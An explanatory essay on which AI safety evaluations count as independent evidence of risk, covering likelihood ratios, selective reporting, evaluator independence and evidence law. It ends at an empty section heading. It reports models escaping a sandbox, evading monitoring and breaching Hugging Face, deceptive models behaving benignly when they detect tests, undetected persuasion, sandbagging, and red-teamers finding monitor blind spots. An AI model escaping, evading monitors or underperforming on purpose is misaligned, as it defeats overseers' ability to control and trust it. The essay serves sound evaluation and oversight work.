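# Which deployment-time safety evaluations count as independent evidence of AI risk

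## What makes an evaluation evidence, and what could make it independent?

An AI safety evaluation is a test, measurement or review done to learn whether an AI system could cause harm. Usually the evaluator gives the system a series of questions or scenarios and studies the responses. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, some evaluators measure what a system can do, such as hacking a network, others look for bad behaviour, such as lying, and others examine the safety procedures of the company that built it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation similarly. Evaluation methods include red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule).

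Much safety testing happens before a company releases a model, while a deployment-time evaluation happens when the system is in use. Companies, regulators and people who sue AI companies all cite such results, and they often disagree about which ones to believe.

### From a test result to a claim about risk

A system's behaviour in a safety test matters mainly as evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) treats a safety evaluation as an inference from test performance to behaviour in conditions the test did not include, and lists three things the inference needs.

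Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers health questions, and some people suspect that it recommends dangerous doses of painkillers. An evaluator asks it twenty dosing questions and gets sound answers to all of them. If the chatbot errs once in a thousand conversations, twenty questions would almost never show it, so the test lacks what Kaur calls statistical sufficiency. The questions must also resemble the ones real users type, including misspelled ones from frightened parents (distributional validity). Kaur also asks for structural generalization, which means the good answers must reflect a general tendency to give safe advice, because a chatbot that had learned only these twenty questions would pass too.

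An evaluation result that is equally likely from a dangerous chatbot and a safe one is not evidence about the risk. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence by dividing the probability of the result if the risk is high by its probability if the risk is acceptable.

### Deployment includes use inside the company

Deployment here covers both public release and internal use, because both put a working system where it can do damage. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. AI companies use models this way for their own code, research and operations, sometimes long before any customer sees them.

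A model can do more damage when it is used inside the company that built it. Kwon and Casper point out that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that an internal model may have permission to change code or launch training runs. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off environment), evaded the company's monitoring and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, use the incident to show what outside testers miss when they see a model only through an external interface. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a post by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem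 because it arose much earlier in development.

The law now partly covers internal use of AI models. California's SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, but separate duties cover internal use. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, notes that companies must explain their risk assessments before using a frontier model extensively in-house, as well as before releasing it. The law is less settled in Europe. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats whether and how far the EU's Act applies to internal use as one of the hardest questions the Act raises.

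Internal use also limits who can hold evidence. When a product is public, users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper observe that internal deployment produces no such signals. Unless the company gives outsiders access, its own records are the only evidence.

### Four origins

The company behind the health chatbot keeps a log of every conversation. An automatic monitor flags any answer that suggests more than the maximum dose on the packet, and over the spring it flags 40 answers in 200,000 conversations. This is an operating record, meaning data that normal use produces without anyone trying to prove anything. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which covers structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, lists operational evidence as its own category, separate from the empirical evidence that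 comes from testing.

In a scheduled review, three doctors from outside the company grade the chatbot's answers to 500 questions every January and July. The usual problem is that the system changes between reviews. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), companies frequently update their systems without giving third parties the access they would need to reassess the risk. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which discusses licensed bodies that would check AI systems, recommends that checking continue after deployment and draw on incidents and real-world use, because a one-off check becomes outdated.

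In August a user takes double the safe dose on the chatbot's advice and ends up in hospital. In a post-incident investigation, the company's engineers pull the conversation, work out which version of the model answered, and try to reproduce the advice. Real investigations can be short. Charnock and colleagues report that staff from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit research groups, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Earlier, in March 2026, METR had spent three weeks at Anthropic on a planned pilot that was not prompted by an incident. One staff member attacked part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents to see what would get past it.

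Then the user sues. The user's lawyers hire an expert, who asks the chatbot 1,000 questions and reports 30 dangerous answers. The company's lawyers hire another expert, who also asks 1,000 questions and reports none. These are dispute-commissioned evaluations. Both experts may be honest but have worded their questions differently or tested different versions of the chatbot. Or one of them may have run five batches and reported only the one most favorable to their client, which is selective reporting and can't be detected from the reported figures alone.

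An operating record does not change its origin when a lawyer staples it to a court filing. What matters is why someone made it.

### Four questions to ask of a result

Who produced it? When, and why? Can anyone run it again? Will a court or a regulator accept it?

To repeat the August investigation, an evaluator would need a snapshot (a preserved copy of the exact model and its settings) and the harness (the software that gives the model its tasks and records what it does). If the company replaced the model in September, both courtroom experts tested a different chatbot from the one that advised the patient. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) identifies this as a general problem for litigants, since a company may update or retire the model whose behaviour is at issue. When a rerun is impossible, a weaker standard may be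 enough. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes that a result can be relied on once someone who was not there can reconstruct the evidence behind it.

The questions about who and why lead to independence, and that word covers two different things.

### Independence of interest and independence of error

An evaluator has independence of interest when they neither gain nor lose from the result and nobody can make them change or withhold it. Each side's expert in the chatbot lawsuit lacks this independence, and so does a company doctor whose bonus depends on the product staying online.

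Courts have faced this problem with TrueAllele, a program that matches DNA samples. Cen and colleagues compare two American rulings. In *Chubbs* (2015), a California court refused to let a defendant's expert inspect the program's source code, partly because peer-reviewed validation studies already existed. In *Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court looked at who had written the studies. The program's developer, who had a financial stake in it, was an author of six of the seven, and the seventh acknowledged his involvement. The studies therefore provided much less independent confirmation than their number suggests.

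Evaluators can have a greater or lesser stake in the result. Under the definition that Adan and colleagues use, an independent evaluator must have no financial conflicts of interest, the practical means to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep doing so.

Two results have independent errors when they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. For example, two university teams with no stake in a chatbot might both test it with the same public bank of neatly spelled questions. If the chatbot fails mainly when users misspell brand names, both teams could wrongly clear it. If each test has a 10 percent chance of clearing a dangerous chatbot and the errors are unrelated, the chance that both tests clear it is 1 percent. If both tests fail in exactly the same circumstances, the chance stays at 10 percent and the second test adds no evidence.

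A company has the same interest in the results of its monitoring log and its laboratory test, but the two may err for quite different reasons, so agreement between them can still be informative.

The shared error that worries AI researchers most is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a deceptive model with this ability could look benign in evaluations and behave differently once deployed. Kaur argues that if a model settles on one way of behaving whenever it detects a test, additional tests can't reveal more about its real tendencies than that one choice does. This holds even if the evaluators have no financial conflicts of interest. Ordinary operating records may avoid some of this problem because the model has less reason to suspect a test, though a model that knows it is being monitored could adjust its behaviour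 there too.

### Admissibility and weight

A court judges evidence on its admissibility, which is whether the court will consider it, and its weight, which is how much it counts once admitted.

A judge's decision to admit or exclude a safety test doesn't show whether the test was good. Suppose the injured user's lawyer finds an online forum where forty anonymous people describe similar bad advice. The judge may well exclude the posts because nobody can cross-examine the people who wrote them, even though the posts could be entirely true. The same judge may admit an expert's report that rests on twenty questions, and the jury may give it almost no weight.

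American law deliberately separates whether evidence is admissible from how much it proves. Hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what it asserts, is generally inadmissible unless an exception applies. The drafters of the federal evidence rules considered having judges instead assess case by case how much such a statement proves, but rejected the proposal, according to their notes reprinted in the U.S. Code (2013). As Cen and colleagues observe, someone challenging an AI system must therefore offer evidence that satisfies the court's standards of reliability and then persuades whoever decides the facts.

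### Why the date of a test matters

The legal phrase *ante litem motam*, roughly "before the lawsuit was set in motion", describes evidence that predates a dispute. It developed in family disputes over inheritance, where a court might hear what a dead relative had said about who was whose child, but only if the relative had said it before the dispute began. In *Hodges v. Hodges* (1890), the judges held that the trial court should not have admitted such remarks because the party offering them had not shown when the speaker made them. The judges quoted an earlier judge's worry that a person might have made an undated statement "with a view to this contest".

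The same thinking governs business records. The leading example is *Hoffman v. Palmer* (1942), which arose after a locomotive struck a car at a Massachusetts crossing in December 1940, killing a woman and severely injuring her husband. Two days later the railroad interviewed its engineer and took a signed statement. He died before trial, and the railroad offered the statement as a record made in the regular course of its business. The Second Circuit upheld its exclusion. Judge Jerome Frank reasoned that routine records earn trust because the people who make them have habits of accuracy, colleagues who would notice a mistake, an employer who would punish one, and no strong motive to lie, whereas the engineer had a strong motive to lie. Frank compared his statement to the formal accounts ship captains give after a disaster, which an older court had complained almost always describe the waves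 as "mountain high".

The opinion compares an earlier court's decision to admit a streetcar conductor's trip report as simple bookkeeping with a later court's refusal to admit a conductor's accident report. Both conductors had the same job and the same duty to file, but only the second knew a claim might follow.

In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the exclusion on slightly different grounds, focusing less on the engineer's motive than on the record's purpose. The majority wrote that the main use of accident reports like this one is "in litigating, not in railroading".

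Both tests apply easily to the health chatbot. The spring monitoring log passes because the company's staff use it to run the product and did not expect a lawsuit when they set it up. A memo the same staff write in October, after the lawyers call, fails both the motive and purpose tests, even if it is entirely accurate.

However, an early date helps only if the evaluation came before the motive to skew it, which can arise well before anyone files a claim. A company about to launch a product, for example, already has a reason to set its monitor's threshold too high. An early date also doesn't protect against flaws in the monitor itself, such as being unable to read misspelled brand names.

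### Outsiders' evidence or the developer's own records

The main disagreement is over independence. Adan and colleagues describe a growing literature which holds that evaluation evidence is credible only if outsiders can scrutinise models independently of their developers. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) summarises a 2024 keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complained that companies write their own tests and "grade themselves". Some groups whose comments appear in NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), a US government report, went further and argued that even contracted auditors tend to strengthen the industry's leaders. NTIA itself recommended a mix of internal and independent evaluation.

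The opposing view, which draws more on the law of evidence than on AI research, is that a developer's log from before anyone had a reason to slant it can be better evidence than an outsider's short visit. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, got four business days with an OpenAI model before its release, though the evaluators' own voluntary standard says that at least 20 are often necessary. Charnock and colleagues say that the investigators who visited OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident could not query the model involved and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Inside knowledge also matters. During its three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that changing one setting could cause the company's systems to mislabel an agent's activity, making a monitor much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly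 non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

That last example also supports outside scrutiny, since it took an outsider to find the hole in the insider's records. Anthropic has also reported incidents in its own testing that it did not notice at first. A deeper problem with relying on a developer's logs, even honestly kept ones, is that the developer chooses which to show. A log's date makes it more trustworthy, but that trust doesn't extend to a selection the company's lawyers make from it months later. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 article in *Science*, Holz credits the labs with disclosing their recent incidents but notes that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

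The two camps therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Most of the objection to the developer's early records would no longer apply if outsiders could choose which ones to examine and read them for themselves, though they still couldn't see what the company never recorded. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised such access. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that they provide less than the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged.

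## How far should one result move a belief about risk?

A safety report should shift a regulator's view of a system's risk by the same factor whether the regulator started out worried or relaxed. Under Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, this factor is the likelihood ratio.

### Prior odds and the likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. Suppose a worried regulator thinks the health chatbot is as likely to be dangerous as acceptable, which gives prior odds (the odds before seeing the test) of 1 to 1. A relaxed regulator puts the chance of danger at 5 percent, which gives prior odds of 1 to 19. An evaluator then reports a result that a dangerous chatbot would produce 80 percent of the time and an acceptable one 20 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4, and both regulators multiply their odds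 by it. The worried regulator's odds become 4 to 1, an 80 percent chance of danger, and the relaxed regulator's become 4 to 19, about a 17 percent chance.

In symbols:

O₁ = O₀ × Λ, where Λ = P(result | high risk) / P(result | acceptable risk)

O₀ stands for the prior odds of high risk, O₁ for the odds after the result, and Λ (the Greek letter lambda) for the likelihood ratio. The vertical bar means "given". A ratio above 1 raises the odds and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

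Calculating the ratio Λ requires numerical definitions of "high risk" and "acceptable risk", and its value depends on those definitions. A regulator who takes an evaluator's ratio at face value therefore also accepts the evaluator's definitions.

### What a clean test is worth

Safety reports often contain a clean result, in which the evaluator ran every prompt and saw no harm. Kaur works out how strong the evidence from such a result can be. Kaur's term "evidential ceiling" means the largest factor by which one result can move the odds under a fixed testing budget. Alarm and reassurance have separate ceilings, because the most alarming outcome (every prompt draws a harmful answer) does not affect how reassuring a clean result can be. For a fixed list of prompts, no outcome is more reassuring than a clean result, so its likelihood ratio is the ceiling on reassurance.

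The formula takes two steps. Let pᵤ be the harm rate of an unsafe system, meaning the chance that one prompt draws a harmful answer, and let pₛ be the harm rate of an acceptable system. The unsafe system gets through one prompt cleanly with probability 1 − pᵤ and through n independent prompts with probability (1 − pᵤ)ⁿ. Dividing by the same expression for the acceptable system gives:

Λ = [(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

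Kaur applies this to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely cited public benchmark. Suppose the unsafe system fails once in 1,000 prompts and the acceptable one once in 2,000. The unsafe system would have no failures on the test about 59 percent of the time and the acceptable one about 77 percent of the time, so the ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.77. After a test with no failures, the worried regulator, who began at 50 percent, should lower that estimate only to about 44 percent.

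The same 520 prompts are much stronger evidence when harm is common. If an unsafe system fails on 1 percent of prompts and the alternative fails on half a percent, a result with no failures has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, which lowers the worried regulator's belief that the system is unsafe from 50 percent to 7 percent. At those rates, Kaur calculates that 458 prompts without a failure would cut the odds tenfold. The table gives Kaur's figures for other rates, each comparing an unsafe system with one that fails half as often.

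| Clean prompts needed to cut the odds of high risk | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Each tenfold drop in the harm rate multiplies the number of prompts needed by ten. Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 independent trials. Under that limit, no fixed list of prompts can even halve the odds if the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. In that case, Kaur recommends that evaluators look for a different kind of evidence instead of writing a longer list.

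How far the odds of high risk must fall before release depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator starts at even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, release makes sense only once the odds of high risk fall to 1 to 100. That is a 100-fold cut, so this regulator needs the bottom row of the table.

### One failure against a clean sheet

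If exactly one of the 520 prompts draws a harmful answer, Kaur's ratio is 1.54 for harm rates of 0.001 and 0.0005. That raises the odds by more than the ratio of 0.77 for no harmful answers lowers them. When harm is rarer still, a test with no harmful answers barely changes the regulator's odds, but a single harmful answer nearly doubles them, because a system that fails twice as often is about twice as likely to produce one.

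The two results carry equal weight at what Kaur calls the crossing rate:

p = ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]

Here r is the acceptable rate divided by the unsafe one, and ln is the natural logarithm. For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, the crossing rate is 0.00133, or about 1 in 750. Observing one failure should move a belief about risk more than observing none if the unsafe rate is below that, and less if it is above.

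Kaur's statement that a clean sheet carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure at a 1 percent rate is easy to misread, because at that rate both results favour the safer system. A system that fails 1 percent of the time should produce about five failures in 520 prompts, and one that fails half as often should produce two or three. A single failure therefore points to the lower rate and cuts the odds of high risk roughly sevenfold. Kaur notes that one failure starts to favour the riskier system below twice the crossing rate, or about 0.27 percent. So a clean sheet outweighs a failure that points the other way only when the riskier system's failure rate is between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent.

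### What the formula assumes

Kaur's formula treats the prompts as independent trials, but benchmarks often contain many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within a family. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about 274 independent prompts, too few for the tenfold cut at a 1 percent rate. Kaur calls this correction an approximation but is confident of its direction.

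Even counting the trials can be difficult. Anthropic reported in its model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model, that four of 328 test prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many of them were bad, so the share of bad responses, which is the rate that matters to users, is missing. Kaur also warns against counting every message from a skilled human attacker as a trial. If the attacker adapts each message to the last reply, a hundred messages make up one attempt.

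The scoring rule must also stay fixed. The scorer decides what counts as harm, so a stricter scorer finds a higher rate of harm in the same model. A finding of no harm is less informative when the scorer, or the detector in live monitoring, misses some harmful cases.

Replacing a passive list of prompts with a good attacker can provide more evidence than adding prompts to the list. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, an expert's campaign breaks an unsafe system 90 percent of the time and an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. If a single campaign fails, the odds of high risk fall ninefold. Getting the same reduction from passive prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 0.001. But if the expert breaks acceptable systems 85 percent of the time, a failed campaign tells evaluators much less, even if the rate for unsafe systems is still 90 percent. To measure that 90 percent,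 evaluators would have to try the attack on a model they know to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports doing so.

### The zero-failure bound

A simpler calculation, which needs no prior, shows which failure rates a run of clean trials makes implausible. If a system fails one time in ten, the chance that it survives 29 independent trials is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7 percent. An evaluator who sees 29 clean trials can say, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 10 percent. In general, n clean trials give an upper bound of 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n) at confidence level c. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for deciding whether to authorise AI systems, gives the number of clean trials needed at 95 percent confidence as 29 for a 10 percent threshold, 299 for 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent.

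By this standard, the health chatbot's twenty good answers rule out only failure rates above about 14 percent. For 520 prompts with no failures, the bound is 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174. Kaur traces the mathematics to a 1983 article in a medical journal. She recommends that laboratories publish these bounds because they already have the data.

A 95 percent confidence bound on a failure rate doesn't mean that the regulator should be 95 percent sure the true rate is below it. For example, 299 trials without a failure are enough to bound the rate below 1 percent at that confidence level. Under Kaur's formula, they cut the odds that the rate is 1 percent rather than half a percent by a factor of about 4.5. A regulator who began at 9 to 1 in favour of the 1 percent rate would still think it about twice as likely as the lower one.

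Srivastava requires the trials behind the bound to be independent and to come from the conditions in which the system operates. Evaluators must also set the threshold before the test, so that they don't choose it to fit the data.

### When the reporter chooses what to show

Suppose an acceptable system passes a test 90 percent of the time, a risky system passes it 30 percent of the time, and the regulator sees every trial. A pass is three times as likely from the acceptable system, so it divides the odds that the system is risky by 3. A regulator who thought the system was 50 percent likely to be risky should lower that estimate to 25 percent after one pass.

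Suppose the developer runs the test three times and reports only the best result. An acceptable system fails all three runs with probability 0.1³, or 0.001, so the developer can show a pass 99.9 percent of the time. A risky system fails all three with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, so the developer can show a pass 65.7 percent of the time. The ratio of these pass rates is 0.999/0.657, or about 1.5, down from 3 with a single run, and the regulator's estimate of the probability that the system is risky should drop only to about 40 percent. One hidden extra run brings the ratio below 2, and with ten runs it is 1.03.

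The full record in this example could have been very informative. Three passes out of three would favour safety by 27 to 1, while one pass and two failures would favour high risk by about 16 to 1. The developer never lies, yet in both cases it reports that the system passed.

*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, an essay on selective reporting, gives a similar example of a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, though nobody knows which side. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If they had planned to report those three flips whatever happened, the chance that the coin favours heads is 89 percent. If they report every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the chance is 6 percent. An earlier essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, gives the general rule, which is to update on both the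 result and the person's choice to report it. It also warns against using the rule as an excuse to ignore every inconvenient argument.

AI companies have already been able to choose which quality scores to publish. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the leaderboard's organisers let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. Their main recommendation is to publish every score permanently.

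Similar models make similar mistakes, so testing 27 versions of one model inflates the best score less than 27 independent tries would. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 such versions can inflate it as much as 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on how alike the versions are. Outsiders usually know neither the number of versions nor how alike they are, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden tries it would take for a published lead to lose its statistical support. On another leaderboard, one third-place claim loses that support if the company made as few as three tries. But 391 of the 394 gaps they checked between neighbouring models lacked support even before they allowed for hidden tries, so selection was often not the main problem.

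The evidence about safety reports is less direct. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, lists selective testing and disclosure as known problems. For example, a developer might report results only for a model with its safeguards on, which can make the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. The usual defence against selective reporting is pre-registration, in which researchers publish their plan before they run the test, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes it as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

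Selected results can still be informative. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, proved that the highest values from a large sample can be more or less useful to a decision maker than the same number of random values, depending on how the data are distributed. In the pass-or-fail example, if the regulator knows that a developer had three runs and still can't show a pass, that is a very strong warning, because it is 343 times as likely with a risky system as with a safe one.

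### One failure out of 5,000 attempts

A company's opponents can also publish selectively. Suppose a critic tries 5,000 times to get dangerous advice out of the health chatbot and publishes one alarming answer. The regulator would accept one failure in 1,000 attempts but not two, so the question is which of these is the chatbot's failure rate.

At the lower failure rate, the chance of at least one failure in 5,000 attempts is 99.3 percent. At the higher rate, it is more than 99.99 percent. The critic would almost certainly have had something to publish either way, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.007, and a regulator who gave the higher rate a 50 percent chance should raise that to 50.2 percent.

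The full count would be far more useful, since we would expect about 5 failures at the lower rate and about 10 at the higher rate. If the critic disclosed 10 failures, the odds of the higher rate would rise about sevenfold. Five failures would lower them by a factor of 4 to 5. If the published answer was the only failure in all 5,000 attempts, that result would favour the lower rate by about 75 to 1, which would be good evidence for the company.

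The single answer does settle whether the chatbot can give dangerous advice at all. Kaur treats this as a separate comparison, between a system that can produce the harmful output and one that can't. If a procedure reports a harm 5 percent of the time when none exists, a reproduced finding has a ratio of 20 on that question, however many attempts came before it. A rare failure may be hard to reproduce, though. If the output is advice that could kill someone or instructions for a weapon, the regulator may only need to know that the chatbot can produce it.

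The same result can be nearly worthless as evidence of how often a system fails but decisive as evidence that it can fail. Lawyers and journalists who present it may not say which claim they mean it to support.

### Why overlapping reports don't multiply

Suppose two organisations each report a clean test, and each result on its own favours safety by 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios to get 9 to 1 is correct only if the two tests have independent errors. In general, the combined ratio is the ratio for one report times the ratio for the other given the first. If the organisations shared prompts, a harness or restricted access, that second ratio may be close to 1.

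*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), a study of how language models combine several reports, uses a simple model to calculate how much a second report adds to the first. Each report is correct with probability r, and δ measures how strongly the reports tend to be right or wrong together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). Two reports from the same source are both correct with probability r² + δr(1 − r). If each report is right 75 percent of the time, one clean report favours safety by 3 to 1. Two clean reports favour it by 9 to 1 when δ is 0, by 4.2 to 1 when δ is 0.5, and by 3 to 1 when δ is 1, as with a copy or paraphrase, which adds no evidence.

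The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Guide to Statistics and Probability for Advocates* (2019) describes how an expert witness treated two deaths as independent in the trial of Sally Clark, a British solicitor convicted in 1999 of murdering two of her sons. The expert took the chance of one sudden infant death in a family like hers, roughly 1 in 8,500, and squared it to get 1 in 73 million. Squaring is valid only if the two deaths were unrelated, and genes or the home environment could have affected both children. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 2003, after it emerged that the defence had never received medical reports suggesting a natural cause for one death.

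Evaluators rarely know how much two tests overlap. For safeguards, Srivastava calculates the lowest and highest rates at which two could fail together. If one fails 10 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, they fail together between 0 and 10 percent of the time. The same limits apply to two tests that miss dangerous systems at those rates, so a cautious reader would assume that the pair misses as often as the better test does alone.

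Two benchmarks with different names may not provide separate evidence. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the user queries. Kaur concludes that the two benchmarks are partly redundant. However, on other measures in the same analysis, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries, so it is unclear how much they overlap.

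### An attempt to weigh a real safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to the company, the model lacked either the stealth or the situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it) that scheming would require. The evidence included five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

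Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tried to weigh that evidence from outside the company. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Google DeepMind only clarified the main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft. For each claim, two of the reviewers considered whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, which is the comparison a likelihood ratio expresses.

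They left numbers out of their main findings, partly because the likelihoods were "highly subjective". Kaur can calculate a ratio because both hypotheses are failure rates and the test counts failures. But nobody knows how often a model with dangerous situational awareness would fail to edit a configuration file, so two careful reviewers could choose quite different likelihoods.

The tests also overlapped. In nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Suppose, for illustration, that each failed test favoured safety by 2 to 1. Treating them as eleven independent tests would give about 2,000 to 1, and treating them as three would give 8 to 1. A more sceptical reviewer who rated each test at 1.5 to 1 would get about 3.4 to 1 from three tests.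 In this example, ignoring the overlap changes the result far more than disagreeing about the value of each test.

Barrett and colleagues found that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the company's claim, one in which the model had to cover its tracks and one in which it had to get past a monitor. Two others were weak evidence against the claim. In one of these, models swayed human decisions 35 to 56 percent of the time without detection, though the reviewers thought the test measured persuasion more than stealth.

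They used verbal grades instead of numbers. They judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities in these tests. The results only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked the abilities in deployment, where it might have better tools, a memory of earlier sessions or sensitive information that someone had given it. A model might also fail such a test because it was bad at using tools or was deliberately underperforming.

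The two reviewers who did the weighing said it was valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful". They still recommend that other reviewers try it if they have time.

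## Who counts as an independent evaluator?

A company can influence an outside evaluation of its AI system by choosing the evaluator, paying for the work, setting the questions, deciding what the evaluator sees, editing the report, or offering the evaluator's staff jobs afterwards. An evaluator may be subject to only some of these influences, so independence of interest comes in degrees.

### A scale from I0 to I3

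Srivastava grades evaluators by their distance from the people who build or run the system. Suppose a company wants to know how often its health chatbot gives dangerous dosing advice. If the engineers who built the chatbot test it, their evidence is I0, the lowest grade. A separate testing team in the same reporting line as the engineers produces I1 evidence. An independent department with its own reporting line, such as an audit office that answers to the board, produces I2 evidence. An external party with no commercial dependence on the outcome produces I3 evidence.

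Srivastava proposes that no one should rely on I0 evidence alone for a system that could cause severe or irreversible harm, and that whoever approves such a system should not be its evaluator or the head of the business that profits from it. Nobody has yet tested whether following the scheme improves decisions.

Srivastava also cautions that evidence being independent "does not make it correct". A university hospital with no ties to the chatbot company would count as I3, but if it asked the chatbot twenty neatly spelled questions, it could miss an error that the company's own engineers would find by reading a day of logs.

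The scale has a gap between I2 and I3. A consultancy that relies on the company for repeat contracts is external but has a commercial stake, so it fits neither grade. Accounting firms that audit large companies are in this position. The I3 definition also covers only commercial interests, so an evaluator could meet it and still need the company's permission to publish. Readers therefore need to know the terms of the evaluator's arrangement with the company as well as the grade.

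### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

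In September Anthropic announced it was working on an evaluation partnership with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. On 15 October it announced it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact parts of their reports, and the evaluators may object publicly. METR is in the third tier, which adds the employee-like access.

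OpenAI's four assessors have different tasks. Apollo Research is assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping OpenAI monitor and debug training.

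| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with internal access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No prior approval; Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
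| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training records and pre-approved employees | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI may request redactions and bars results about internal-only models |

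### Choosing and paying the evaluator

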